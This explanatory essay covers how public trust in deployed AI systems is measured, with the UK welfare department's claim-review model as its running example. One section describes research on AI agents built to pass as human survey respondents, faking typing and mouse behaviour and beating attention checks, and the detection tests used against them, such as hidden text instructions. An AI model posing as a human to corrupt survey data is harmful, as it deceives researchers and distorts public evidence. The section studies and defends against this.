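# Measuring Public Trust in Deployed AI Systems over Time

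## What trust in an AI system means and whose trust counts

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is people's willingness to let AI systems, or the organisations that run them, handle something that matters to them. Governments, companies and academic researchers estimate it, mostly with surveys and sometimes from online posts or people's behaviour. Many repeat their estimates and report whether trust has risen or fallen. People then use the figures to argue about whether a system already in use should stay, spread or change. How much the figures can add to these arguments depends on what "trust" means and whose trust they measure.

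In November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs much of the country's welfare system, was testing an AI model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age on low incomes, and the reviews check whether a claim is accurate. The department said that staff would make all the decisions, but the test raised concerns about bias, transparency and stress for claimants. In a written answer of October 2026, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department stated that it uses no AI or machine-learning model to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. That wording does not rule out software that points staff towards a claim.

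Suppose a claimant, Ruth, has never heard of the model that picked out her claim. If a researcher wants to measure her trust in it, there may not yet be any trust to measure. Her lack of awareness would not be unusual. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes another of the department's tools, which reads about 25,000 scanned letters and documents a day and flags people who may need urgent help. The Independent mentions reports that the department does not tell claimants about this tool.

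### Trust and three things that resemble it

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another", based on an expectation that the other party will do something important to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. They had colleagues and managers in mind and limited the definition to parties who seem to act with a will of their own. Lee and See applied the idea to machines in *Trust in automation* (2004). They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a piece of automation, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

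The two definitions differ slightly. Lee and See classify trust as an attitude, using a psychological framework in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. A "willingness" is closer to an intention. Few survey questions are precise enough to distinguish the two. A working definition that covers both is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system or its operator, based on expecting it to do what it should.

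Both definitions require vulnerability, which makes them hard to apply to Ruth. Mayer and colleagues require the trusting person to recognise the risk. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, they say that someone who leaves the house unarmed every morning without considering an alternative shows confidence rather than trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) likewise holds that trust does not exist where a person perceives no risk. It also distinguishes a lack of trust from distrust, which involves believing that the other party may act against one's interests. So Ruth neither trusts nor distrusts the model, though she may have confidence, in Luhmann's sense, in the department. If the researcher describes the model to her and asks for a score out of ten, she will probably give one, but she will have to make it up on the spot from what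 she thinks of the department, computers, or her last call to the helpline.

Now suppose Ruth has read about the model and knows that it may single her out by mistake. Whether or not she trusts it, three other things may also be true of her, and researchers can easily mistake any of them for trust.

The first is reliance, which means acting on what a system says or does. When the review letter arrives, Ruth sends in her bank statements. She keeps claiming because she has no other way to pay the rent. Mayer and colleagues point out that people without alternatives may cooperate with a party they do not trust. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, note that people also use technology products from developers they distrust when, for instance, their job requires it. People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See describe operators who trust a piece of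 automation and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on.

Acceptance is different again, and means being willing to see a system in use, or at least to put up with it. Ruth might accept the model while expecting it to treat her badly, because she thinks that the state has to check claims somehow and that overworked staff would choose no better. Researchers often conflate acceptance with trust. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, quotes a definition of trust as people's willingness to accept AI, believe its suggestions and decisions, share tasks with it and give it information and support. Someone could score high on that definition by being trusting, compliant or merely helpful.

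General optimism about AI is the least specific of the three. Ruth may believe that AI will find new medicines and make the country richer, but this forecast about the technology doesn't imply any view on its use in benefit reviews.

A claimant can therefore rely on a system, accept it, and feel hopeful about AI in general, yet not trust the software that selected her claim. If four surveys each measured one of these responses and reported it as "trust in AI", three would count her as a supporter and one as a sceptic.

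### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that a person holds towards a system. Trustworthiness is how far the system and the people who run it deserve that trust, for example by being accurate, fair, safe and answerable. Jacovi and colleagues call the two "entirely disentangled", since people can trust a system that does not deserve it or fail to trust one that does. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with principles of AI ethics, and found that the papers frequently conflated the two ideas.

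Trust and trustworthiness can each be present without the other, so there are four possible combinations. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned; nobody intervened, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See contrast such accidents with the operators in some paper mills who trusted automated controllers too little, rejected them, and so lost much of their potential benefit. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk given at the Houses of Parliament, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives an everyday example of well-placed trust. She trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it has made itself vulnerable to her by taking them back without asking questions.

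The remaining combination is deserved distrust, and the DWP provides an example. Big Issue, citing The Guardian, reported that the department's own assessment of a machine-learning programme for detecting benefit fraud had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity", and that the programme had shown bias on factors such as age, disability and nationality. Claimants therefore had good reason to doubt that the programme would treat them fairly.

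The crew and O'Neill in the sock shop would both report high trust, so a survey of trust cannot tell them apart, though it can distinguish the crew from the mill operators.

O'Neill rejects three common beliefs about trust: that it has declined, that there should be more of it, and that someone ought to rebuild it. She says opinion polls give little evidence of a general decline, since people still mistrusted journalists and politicians, as they had twenty years earlier, and still trusted judges and nurses. "More trust is not an intelligent aim", she says, because the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much of it. She recommends trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused". She also argues that those who want trust cannot rebuild it themselves, because other people give it. They can only be trustworthy and offer usable evidence that they are.

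O'Neill argues that to place trust well, a person has to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. She would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. People asked whether they trust teachers can therefore sensibly reply, "To do what?" Ruth could ask the researcher the same question. She might trust the model to notice a mistyped rent figure but not to treat disabled claimants fairly. Honesty is harder to apply to software, and some philosophers hold that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it. Duenser and Douglas reply that people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. Ruth would then judge the department's honesty, both in what it tells her about the model and in what it does with the results.

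O'Neill concludes that polls are "very bad guides" to how much trust there is, because they leave out the distinctions people make in daily life about whom to trust with what. This objection is strong against questions like "Do you trust politicians?" but much weaker against a question that names a system and a task. Better wording doesn't answer her second point, that even a perfectly measured rise in trust is an improvement only if the trust goes to something that deserves it.

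### Users, decision subjects, bystanders and the public

Most research on trust in automation concerns users, such as pilots, ships' officers and plant operators. In the benefits case, the users are the department's staff, who see what the model has flagged and decide what to do. Ruth is a decision subject, a person about whom a system makes or informs a decision, whether or not they use the system or know about it. Her children are bystanders, because nobody is assessing them but a mistaken review that delays the family's money would affect them. A pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car is also a bystander. Users, decision subjects and bystanders together make up the affected population, meaning everyone whose interests the system affects.

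Most adults in Britain do not claim Universal Credit, so when members of the general public answer a question about AI in the benefits system, most are saying how other people's claims should be handled. Their view matters in a democracy, and they pay for the system. But they have little to lose if the model makes a mistake, and by the definitions above, a person with nothing at stake can have an opinion about the model but not trust in it.

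Users and decision subjects also trust the same system with different things. In Jacovi and colleagues' example of credit scoring, a loan officer who follows a score risks the borrower defaulting, while the applicant risks being refused or charged a higher interest rate than they deserve. Making the score stricter could reduce the officer's risk but increase the applicant's. If the DWP's model sent staff only to claims with errors, staff would have reason to trust it, but claimants from one group might still face far more reviews than others whose claims contain just as many errors. Averaging trust across users and decision subjects would hide this conflict.

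### AI as an institution

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) argue that the standard model of trust breaks down at every stage for decision subjects. In that model, a person forms beliefs about a system's trustworthiness, decides whether to be vulnerable to it, and then acts. But "the general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI." They cannot form sound beliefs about a system's ability, because they lack the expertise and often do not know that they have met one. Deciding whether AI is good for society is also different from weighing the risk of depending on a colleague for a task. Finally, they cannot act on their decision because nobody offered them a choice, so their distrust cannot push companies to improve the way a boycott does.

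Knowles and Richards conclude that the object of public trust or distrust is "AI-as-an-institution", the wider arrangement that sets rules for the companies and agencies that build and use AI, and has the means to enforce them. The idea comes from sociological work on how people live with systems too large to inspect. A hospital patient who sees a white coat, for example, assumes that someone else has checked the doctor's training and that someone punishes doctors who break the rules. Knowles and Richards think the public distrusts AI because it can see no such arrangement. They doubt that explaining how models work would help, and think it might even do harm by implying that each citizen is supposed to check the software personally. They instead want expert auditors who have access to documentation and the power to act on what they find.

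This argument rests on sociological theory, not on data about why particular people distrust AI, so its claim about the cause of distrust needs separate evidence. It also fits some systems better than others. Ruth cannot test the DWP's model, but someone who chooses to use a chatbot can try it on a subject they know well and form a view of that one system. The remedy also calls for caution, because O'Neill argues that many accountability schemes backfire. She quotes a midwife who found that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. A highly visible audit regime could reassure people while making the audited work worse.

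If Knowles and Richards are even partly right, Ruth's answer about the benefits model would mostly reflect whether she believes anyone is policing such models. Her reported trust could fall after a scandal at a company she has never dealt with, or rise when a regulator imposes a large fine, even if the benefits model had not changed.

### Outcome measures and proxies

An outcome measure records whether an activity has achieved its purpose. For the DWP's model, candidates include the share of reviews that find a real error, the number of people whose reviews find no error, and the differences in those figures between groups of claimants. A proxy is measured in place of the thing of interest because it is easier to measure.

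The written answer of October 2026 shows how much the two can differ. Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion the department had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, the British legal term for attributes such as age, disability and race. Those figures would have measured the outcomes of a particular use of AI. The department said it made no direct referrals of this kind, and it gave none of the figures. Instead, it cited the overall level of benefit fraud, 2.2 per cent compared with a peak of 3.0 per cent in the financial year ending 2022, as evidence of strong controls. The overall level is a real outcome, but it is a distant proxy for the effect of any single piece of software, because extra staff, new legal powers and the state of the economy could all change it.

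Trust figures are also tempting to use as evidence that a deployment is going well, because a survey costs less than an audit, needs no access to the model, and yields one number that anyone can follow from year to year. For the number to show this, at least four conditions must hold. The respondents must include people with something to lose, and their answers must be about the deployment rather than AI in general. Their trust must be warranted, meaning that the system's trustworthiness caused it. Finally, the organisation that runs the system must not have too strong an incentive to raise the number, because a measure tends to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once people are rewarded for raising it (Goodhart's law).

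In a note to *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), O'Neill accepts that consumer rankings can help people to place trust, but only if a representative sample of people has responded to a standardised product. Otherwise, she writes, polls "cannot provide evidence for trustworthiness". An AI system is much less likely than a kettle to count as standardised if its operator keeps updating it, and if one person encounters it as a chatbot and another as an unexplained letter about their benefits.

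## Who is asked: the general public and the people a system decides about

O'Neill's condition that a representative sample must respond doesn't specify whom the sample should represent. A poll of British adults and a poll of Universal Credit claimants can each be representative of their group and still produce different results about the same benefits model. Polls also differ in how well they represent their group, depending largely on how the pollster found the respondents.

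### Drawing and weighting a sample

A researcher first chooses the population the result should describe, such as all adults living in the UK, and then looks for a sampling frame, a list that covers as much of that population as possible. Lists of residential addresses are common. The researcher draws addresses at random and invites people who live there to take part. This produces a probability sample, in which everyone in the frame has a known probability of selection, so the researcher can estimate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population by chance.

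Many polling organisations do this once, put the people who agree into a standing panel, and draw the sample for each new survey from it. Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, recruits its American Trends Panel by post from randomly chosen home addresses. For a survey on AI in February 2026, it sampled 5,854 panel members, of whom 5,119 (87%) responded (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). The response rate falls to 3% when it includes the people Pew approached who never joined the panel or had since left it.

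A low response rate can bias a survey if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. This is a risk for surveys of trust, because people who distrust large institutions may also be less likely to answer a letter from one. If so, the survey would overstate trust.

Weighting deals with part of the problem. The researcher gives each respondent a weight, roughly the number of people in the population for whom that respondent stands. Anyone who had double the usual chance of selection counts for half as much. The researcher then adjusts the weights until the sample matches official statistics on characteristics such as age, sex, education and ethnicity. If a group makes up 4% of the population but 6% of the sample, each member gets a weight of 4/6, or about 0.67. The estimate is then

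T = Σ wᵢtᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where tᵢ is person i's answer and wᵢ is their weight. This cannot correct for a characteristic that official statistics leave out, and there are no official statistics on how many people distrust institutions.

Unequal weights also make an estimate less precise. Pew reports a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for its sample of 5,119 people, while a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 1.4. Pew's margin is what a simple random sample of about 3,750 people would have. It covers only chance differences between samples, not errors from non-response or from people misunderstanding the question.

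### Opt-in panels and bogus respondents

In an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up, often after seeing an online advertisement, and earn money or other rewards for completing surveys. Nobody knows what chance any particular adult had of joining. Companies can weight the results by age or region, but this works only if the volunteers think like other people of the same age and region. Sometimes their views are similar enough, and Pew accepts that opt-in polls can be about as accurate as traditional ones in elections.

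Opt-in polls can also be badly wrong. In December 2023, one found that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth", and the result made headlines. Pew Research Center put the same question, in the same format, to 5,140 members of its own panel, and 3% of those under 30 agreed (*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 2024). Pew disliked the wording, because "myth" is ambiguous and people with no opinion tend to agree with whatever statement they see, but both polls used it, so it cannot explain the gap.

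Pew attributes such gaps to "bogus respondents", who click through surveys for the reward without answering sincerely. In an earlier Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, although the true share rounds to zero. Some of these people may have given a false age or ethnicity to get past screening questions.

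The damage bogus answers do depends on how common the attitude is. Suppose a fraction b of the answers are bogus, a fraction q of those are "yes", and a fraction p of sincere respondents say yes. The poll's result will then be (1 − b)p + bq. If p is 3% and bogus respondents choose between yes and no at random, 36% of the answers would have to be bogus to produce a result of 20%. But if half of the sincere respondents trust a system, the same bogus answers would not change the result. An overall trust figure may therefore stay accurate despite a share of bogus answers that would badly distort an estimate of something rare, such as having had a benefit claim reviewed with the help of AI.

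Using an opt-in panel to find decision subjects is even riskier, because people may claim whatever status qualifies them for the reward. When Pew asked 16 yes/no questions on topics that included collecting Social Security and receiving workers' compensation, young and Hispanic opt-in respondents were especially likely to say yes to ten or more, though hardly anyone could truthfully do so. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a November 2026 comparison of American surveys about AI, excluded opt-in polls.

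### Answers written by AI

Fraud was common in online surveys before AI agents could take them. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) quotes estimates of 15–30% in market research. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an agent that can complete a whole survey by itself. Its instructions include an invented person's age, income, education and politics, and it keeps a record of its earlier answers so that later ones fit. It can also simulate human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who are not reading. When Westwood set it tasks that few people can do, such as writing code in the programming language FORTRAN, it declined 97.7% of the time. Each survey cost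 about five cents to complete, and the typical reward was $1.50.

Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. Those polls had about 1,600 respondents on average. The race was very close, though, and it would take many more fake answers to turn a majority who distrust AI into a minority.

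The experiment showed what an agent can do, but did not measure how many agents are answering surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that passing one survey is much easier than keeping up an account on a managed panel, where the company checks identities, devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. Prolific also funded a study that found text probably written by AI in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks (Retraction Watch, *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*). Westwood replied that outsiders could not check Prolific's detection tool.

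Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (October 2026) provided better evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and chose the five that caught many agents but hardly any humans. One checks for typing that is too fast or too even, and another uses instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of these five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been humans who looked up or pasted answers. An agent whose designer knew the tests in advance always escaped detection, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, while human participants earned $1.

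Contamination matters more when the survey is about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating on Mechanical Turk was 2.33, but it fell to 1.22 once the researchers removed the responses that had failed a test. Participants tested in person averaged about 0.86. Some of the removed responses may have come from humans rather than agents, since people who use AI to take surveys presumably think it acceptable. Even so, keeping those responses would have greatly overstated how acceptable people find this use of AI, and similar responses could distort measures of trust in AI in the same way.

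The detection tests may also miss people who take the survey themselves but ask a chatbot to help with some answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. This doesn't prove that they used AI, but it is a reason to be cautious about written explanations of why people trust a system.

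Random recruitment is probably the strongest defence against bots. Pew Research Center points out that someone running several bot accounts on opt-in panels could in theory earn $30,000 a month, whereas members of its own panel have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month on average. A member could still ask a chatbot for answers, but no one could do so on a large scale. Westwood recommends that researchers who have to use opt-in panels ask the provider how it verifies identities and how many surveys each person can take. Zhang and colleagues add that researchers should keep changing their detection tests, since the only agent that reliably escaped detection was one whose designer had seen the tests.

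### Oversampling in the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes' survey

A probability sample can represent the country well and still include too few of the people a system is most likely to harm. Two British research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tried to fix this in their survey *How do people feel about AI?* In autumn 2024 they invited 5,650 members of a randomly recruited panel, and 3,513 (62%) took part. Most answered online, but 222 who did not use the internet or preferred the telephone answered by phone.

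The institutes' first survey, in 2022/23, covered 17 uses of AI but asked each person about only some of them, which made the samples for small groups even smaller. Modhvadia, in slides also titled *How do people feel about AI?*, describes "voices getting lost within a nationally representative framing". The second survey asked everyone about all eight uses it covered. The institutes also oversampled people on low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people, which means they recruited more members of these groups than a proportional sample would contain. This makes the estimates for each group more precise. The institutes then used weights to return each group to its true share in the national figures.

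The institutes wanted to oversample Black people and get 380 responses, which would have given a margin of error of about five points. The panel had only 353 Black members, and 198 replied when all of them were invited, so the margin was about seven points. The survey probably also missed many digitally excluded people, because the institutes had little information about panel members' digital skills or access to devices.

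39% of the public were concerned about facial recognition in policing, but 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents were. These gaps are well beyond the margins of error. In the same survey, 91% of the public thought police facial recognition was beneficial, so reporting only that figure would have hidden the concern among most Black respondents. Black and Asian respondents were not wary of AI in general. About 80% of each group saw benefits in general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT, compared with 63% of the public.

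Concern about using AI to assess eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44% in the first survey to 59% in the second. The institutes describe such comparisons as indicative, not conclusive, because they surveyed different people each time and extended the second survey from Great Britain to the whole UK. But only 4% of respondents to the second survey were from Northern Ireland, so adding it can explain very little of the 15-point rise.

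People on low incomes saw less net benefit in AI even when the institutes held age, education, digital skills and other factors constant. Political views mattered too. *Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) used the same data to score each person from −3 to +3 by subtracting their level of concern from the level of benefit they saw. For welfare assessment, the most left-wing third of respondents averaged −0.6 and the most right-wing third +0.2. People who will never claim benefits may therefore mostly be expressing a view of the welfare state when they give an opinion of welfare assessment software.

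### Trust in a system that few people know about

In the institutes' survey, 93% of people had heard of driverless cars and 90% had heard of facial recognition in policing, but only 18% had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for benefits. Since 59% were concerned about this use, at least 41% were concerned about something they knew only from the survey's short description.

Like Ruth before she read about the model, such people neither trusted nor distrusted the systems in use. If pollsters asked them for a trust score anyway, the published figure would be

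T = aTₐ + (1 − a)Tᵤ

where a is the share of people who are aware of the system, Tₐ is their average score, and Tᵤ is the average first impression of everyone else. Suppose that aware people give a score of 40 out of 100 and unaware people give 55. With awareness at 18%, the overall score is 52.3. If a news story then raised awareness to 50%, and the newly aware came to think like those who already knew, the score would fall to 47.5. The system would be the same as before, and so would the average in each group.

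Even the 18% is hard to interpret, because someone can have heard of such software without knowing whether it has ever assessed them. The institutes asked about personal experience only for language models and mental health chatbots, because they expected people to have difficulty saying whether AI had played a part in, for example, a decision about their loan.

A more informative poll would report awareness separately and give trust scores only for people who had already heard of the system. For a system as obscure as this one, that would exclude about four fifths of the sample. The excluded answers would still give some idea of how the public might react if the system became better known.

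### Claimants and non-claimants

Low income is only a rough guide to who claims benefits. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared claimants with non-claimants directly in three studies with 3,249 participants. It mainly measured how strongly people preferred AI or a human official to handle a claim, which is different from how much they trusted either. Someone might prefer the official because they enjoy talking to a person, or prefer a program they distrust because they urgently need the money and expect a faster decision.

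The first study had 987 American participants, about 20% of whom were claimants. Each person considered 36 imaginary AI programs that would decide claims one to six weeks faster than public servants, who took eight weeks, but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more claims. For each program, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). Those who answered for themselves would accept a loss of about 2.4 percentage points in accuracy for each week saved. Claimants scored the AI programs 5.9 points lower than non-claimants on average, and the gap ranged from 0.3 to 12.8 points depending on the program.

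Other participants had to answer as if they belonged to the opposite group. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide by 6.4 points, while claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points.

For the second study, Dong and colleagues recruited 1,462 people in the UK, about half of them on Universal Credit. This time they paid participants an extra three pence for each guess within five points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, whereas claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by only 0.9 points, which could have been due to chance. There was no good evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon. Asking the general public what claimants would accept is therefore a poor substitute for surveying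 claimants.

The gap between the groups' own preferences was 5.7 points, close to the American figure. British participants accepted a larger loss of accuracy, about five percentage points for each week saved. But when the AI program was exactly as fast and accurate as an official, they slightly preferred the official, with an average score of 45.4.

The British study also included a question about trust in the government, rather than in the software. Participants said whether their trust in the government would rise or fall if it replaced some officials with the program they had just considered. Across the programs, people who were more averse to the AI also expected to lose more trust, with correlations of 0.77 for claimants and 0.84 for non-claimants. Lost trust was more closely related to lost accuracy than to speed. These correlations are probably higher than they would be in real life,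 because each person answered the two questions in a row about an imaginary program.

Some participants learned that claimants could appeal to a human official, and a check confirmed that they believed it. But the right to appeal had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. In the Ada–Turing survey, 65% of people said that procedures for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI. The two results are compatible if a right of appeal makes people less anxious about a program without making them want it. Or people who see an appeal procedure on a list of safeguards may overestimate how much it would change their minds.

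The third study was a conjoint experiment, which infers what people value from their choices between options with varying features. In it, 800 Americans chose between 30 pairs of AI programs. The programs had waiting times up to 50% shorter than a human baseline of 40 working days, and false rejections up to 50% above a baseline rate of 30%. Claimants put about half as much weight on speed as non-claimants did (50.6% less), but almost as much on accuracy (9.1% less). So claimants' dislike of AI in the first two studies doesn't seem to come from a greater fear of mistakes. They may have had less interest in the speed that AI offers, or they may have cared about something the experiments left out. The conjoint study did not offer a human option, so it cannot show whether claimants would have preferred one.

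It was also less clear here which group understood the other better. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about speed (by 8.2 points) and accuracy (by 4.9 points), but claimants underestimated how much non-claimants cared about accuracy (by 8.0 points).

Dong and colleagues recruited all their participants on Prolific, for a study openly named "Artificial Intelligence in Social Welfare". The American sample in the first study matched the population on age, sex and ethnicity but was still opt-in. The first two studies ran in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so AI-generated answers are unlikely to have affected them much. A larger problem is that claimants who struggle with computers are unlikely to join an online panel. If they are more averse to AI than other claimants, the true gap is wider than 5.7 or 5.9 points.

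### Weighting by exposure

Even a gap that everyone accepts as real can almost disappear from a national average. Let N be the average score of non-claimants, and suppose that claimants make up 20% of the sample and score 5.9 points lower, as in the first American study. The overall average is then

0.8N + 0.2(N − 5.9) = N − 1.18

The overall average is 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points above the claimants' average. If claimants' scores later fell by another ten points, the overall average would fall by only two.

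An alternative is to give people more weight the more a system affects them. If eᵢ is person i's exposure to the system, the average becomes

T = Σ wᵢeᵢtᵢ / Σ wᵢeᵢ

The survey weights wᵢ still correct for how the researcher drew the sample. The formula gives the ordinary average if everyone has the same exposure, and the claimants' average if only claimants have any. If each claimant has ten times the exposure of each non-claimant, claimants receive 71% of the total weight, and the result is 4.2 points below the non-claimants' average, compared with 1.2 points for the ordinary average.

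Weighting by headcount estimates what the population as a whole thinks, so it gives the right figure for predicting whether a policy will keep its political support or for deciding how to spend taxpayers' money. Weighting by exposure is more useful for judging how the deployment is going for the people subject to the system's decisions, because it estimates their attitudes.

Exposure has no single correct measure. A researcher could count how many decisions the system makes about each person in a year, or multiply that count by the person's expected loss from mistakes per decision. For police facial recognition, counting decisions would give the most weight to people who often walk past the cameras, while including expected loss would give more weight to people the system is more likely to misidentify. Researchers who publish a figure weighted by exposure should therefore say how they measured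 exposure and report each group's average separately.

Heavy weights also reduce precision. If a survey of 1,000 people includes 200 claimants and gives each of them ten times the weight of a non-claimant, its overall average is about as precise as that of an equally weighted sample of 377 people. Oversampling claimants avoids much of this loss.

Exposure weighting can also miss people whom the system has driven away. Dong and colleagues warn that fear of being falsely accused of fraud could stop people from applying for benefits. People who give up their claims have no decisions to count, so their exposure is zero, and average trust could rise because the most distrustful claimants had left. Including people who recently stopped claiming, or who were eligible but never applied, would reduce this bias.

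Finally, people cannot report their exposure to a system they have never heard of. Ruth would not know how many times the model had checked her claim. The Department for Work and Pensions might be able to work out the number from its records, but a researcher would need the department's cooperation and Ruth's consent to link those records to her answers.

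## What is asked: question wording, scales and the object of trust

Even with linked records and a perfect sample of claimants, someone would still have to write the questions. Ruth might give different answers about AI in general, a named product such as ChatGPT, the company that built the benefits model, the department that runs it, and the use of the model to choose claims for review. Pollsters describe answers to all five questions as trust in AI.

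### The object of trust

A question about AI in general is easy to repeat in other countries and years, because it doesn't depend on which products are on sale. But respondents have to decide what "AI" means, and one may think of a chatbot while another thinks of a police camera. Respondents also have to guess what they are being asked to trust it with.

Reported trust in AI depends heavily on the task named in the question. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adult citizens how much they trusted AI to do four things. 47% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, and 45% trusted it not much or not at all. The split was 38% to 52% for creating original ideas, 32% to 56% for making unbiased decisions, and 23% to 64% for making ethical decisions. Net trust therefore ranged from +2 to −41. The same people answered all four questions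 with the same answer options, so the sample cannot explain the range. Choosing benefit claims for review requires both accuracy and fairness, so if Ruth were asked about AI in general, she would have to decide which to consider.

The American polling company Morning Consult varied the institution instead. For *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), it asked 1,048 adults on 6 May whom they trusted to use AI responsibly. Net trust was +16 for the respondents themselves, +7 for their families and +5 for their friends. It was negative for every type of organisation, including healthcare providers (−1) and the federal government (−28). The same software could therefore get a much lower trust score in a benefits office than in a hospital because of who runs it.

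People also distinguish between a product and its maker. In the report, ChatGPT has a net trust of +18 in the United States, while its maker, OpenAI, has +9. Part of this gap may be because more people have an opinion of ChatGPT than of OpenAI.

### Net trust and people without an opinion

On the same day in May, Morning Consult asked, "In general, how much do you trust AI, if at all?" Of the respondents, 15% answered "a lot", 22% "some", 27% "a little" and 36% "not at all". Laughlin combines the last two groups and concludes that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI. Counting "a little" as trust could support the opposite conclusion, since 64% said they trusted AI at least a little.

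The company's figures for brands look much better. It asks people whether they trust particular brands "to do the right thing", and in April 2026 the average net trust of ten AI brands was +8.5. In a breakdown for March and April that covers nine of the ten, on average 25% of people trusted a brand a lot or somewhat, 17% trusted it not much or not at all, and 58% didn't know or had no opinion. Among those with an opinion, about 60% trusted the brand and 40% distrusted it, so leaving out the others raises net trust from +8 to +19.

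| | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust | Net trust among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine brands | 25% | 17% | 58% | +8 | +19 |
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | +43 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | +16 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | +12 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | +31 |

Meta AI and Anthropic have the same net trust, but most people have an opinion of Meta AI, and those people are closely divided. Few have an opinion of Anthropic, and those who do trust it by almost two to one. In general, if a share o of people have an opinion and a share s of those people trust the brand, then

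net trust = o(2s − 1)

Obscure brands therefore score close to zero however good or bad their reputation is among the people who know them.

The general question and the brand questions don't necessarily contradict each other. The published answers to the general question add up to 100% without a "no opinion" category. The average brand's 25% trust would rise to the 37% who trust AI a lot or some if, when pressed, about a fifth of the people without an opinion chose trust and the rest chose distrust. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The two sets of questions also differ in their object, answer options and samples.

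Changing the denominator can also make brands look worse. Morning Consult divides the share of people who distrust each brand by the share who are aware of it. On this measure, AI ranks tenth for distrust out of 198 brand categories, just above social media. About 11% of all American adults distrust xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but 37% of those aware of it do. Morning Consult sells this brand tracking and advertises it in the report, so it benefits if executives believe the report's claim that distrust is "a growing threat to the AI industry". This doesn't make the percentages wrong, but it is a good reason to rely on them rather than on the report's headings.

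### Middle answers

Both a "no opinion" answer and a middle answer let people avoid taking sides. Roser compared five probability surveys of Americans from 2026, which asked about concern, harm and whether AI is good or bad for society, not about trust. In Pew's survey of 3,488 adults in June, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 37% chose the middle answer and 9% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that also offered a middle answer, 9% were positive. In a Quinnipiac University telephone poll in March, by contrast, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% expected more harm than good.

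Leaving out the middle answers does not remove the gap between the surveys. Of the people in Pew's survey who took a side, 15% were positive, compared with 38% in Quinnipiac's. Perhaps many in Pew's middle group would have chosen the positive side if forced to pick one. The questions also measure different attitudes, since someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel more worried than excited.

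More people were negative than positive in all five surveys, so that conclusion does not depend on any one wording. The size of the positive minority does depend on the wording, so saying that only 9% of Americans have a positive view of AI would be misleading without mentioning the middle answer.

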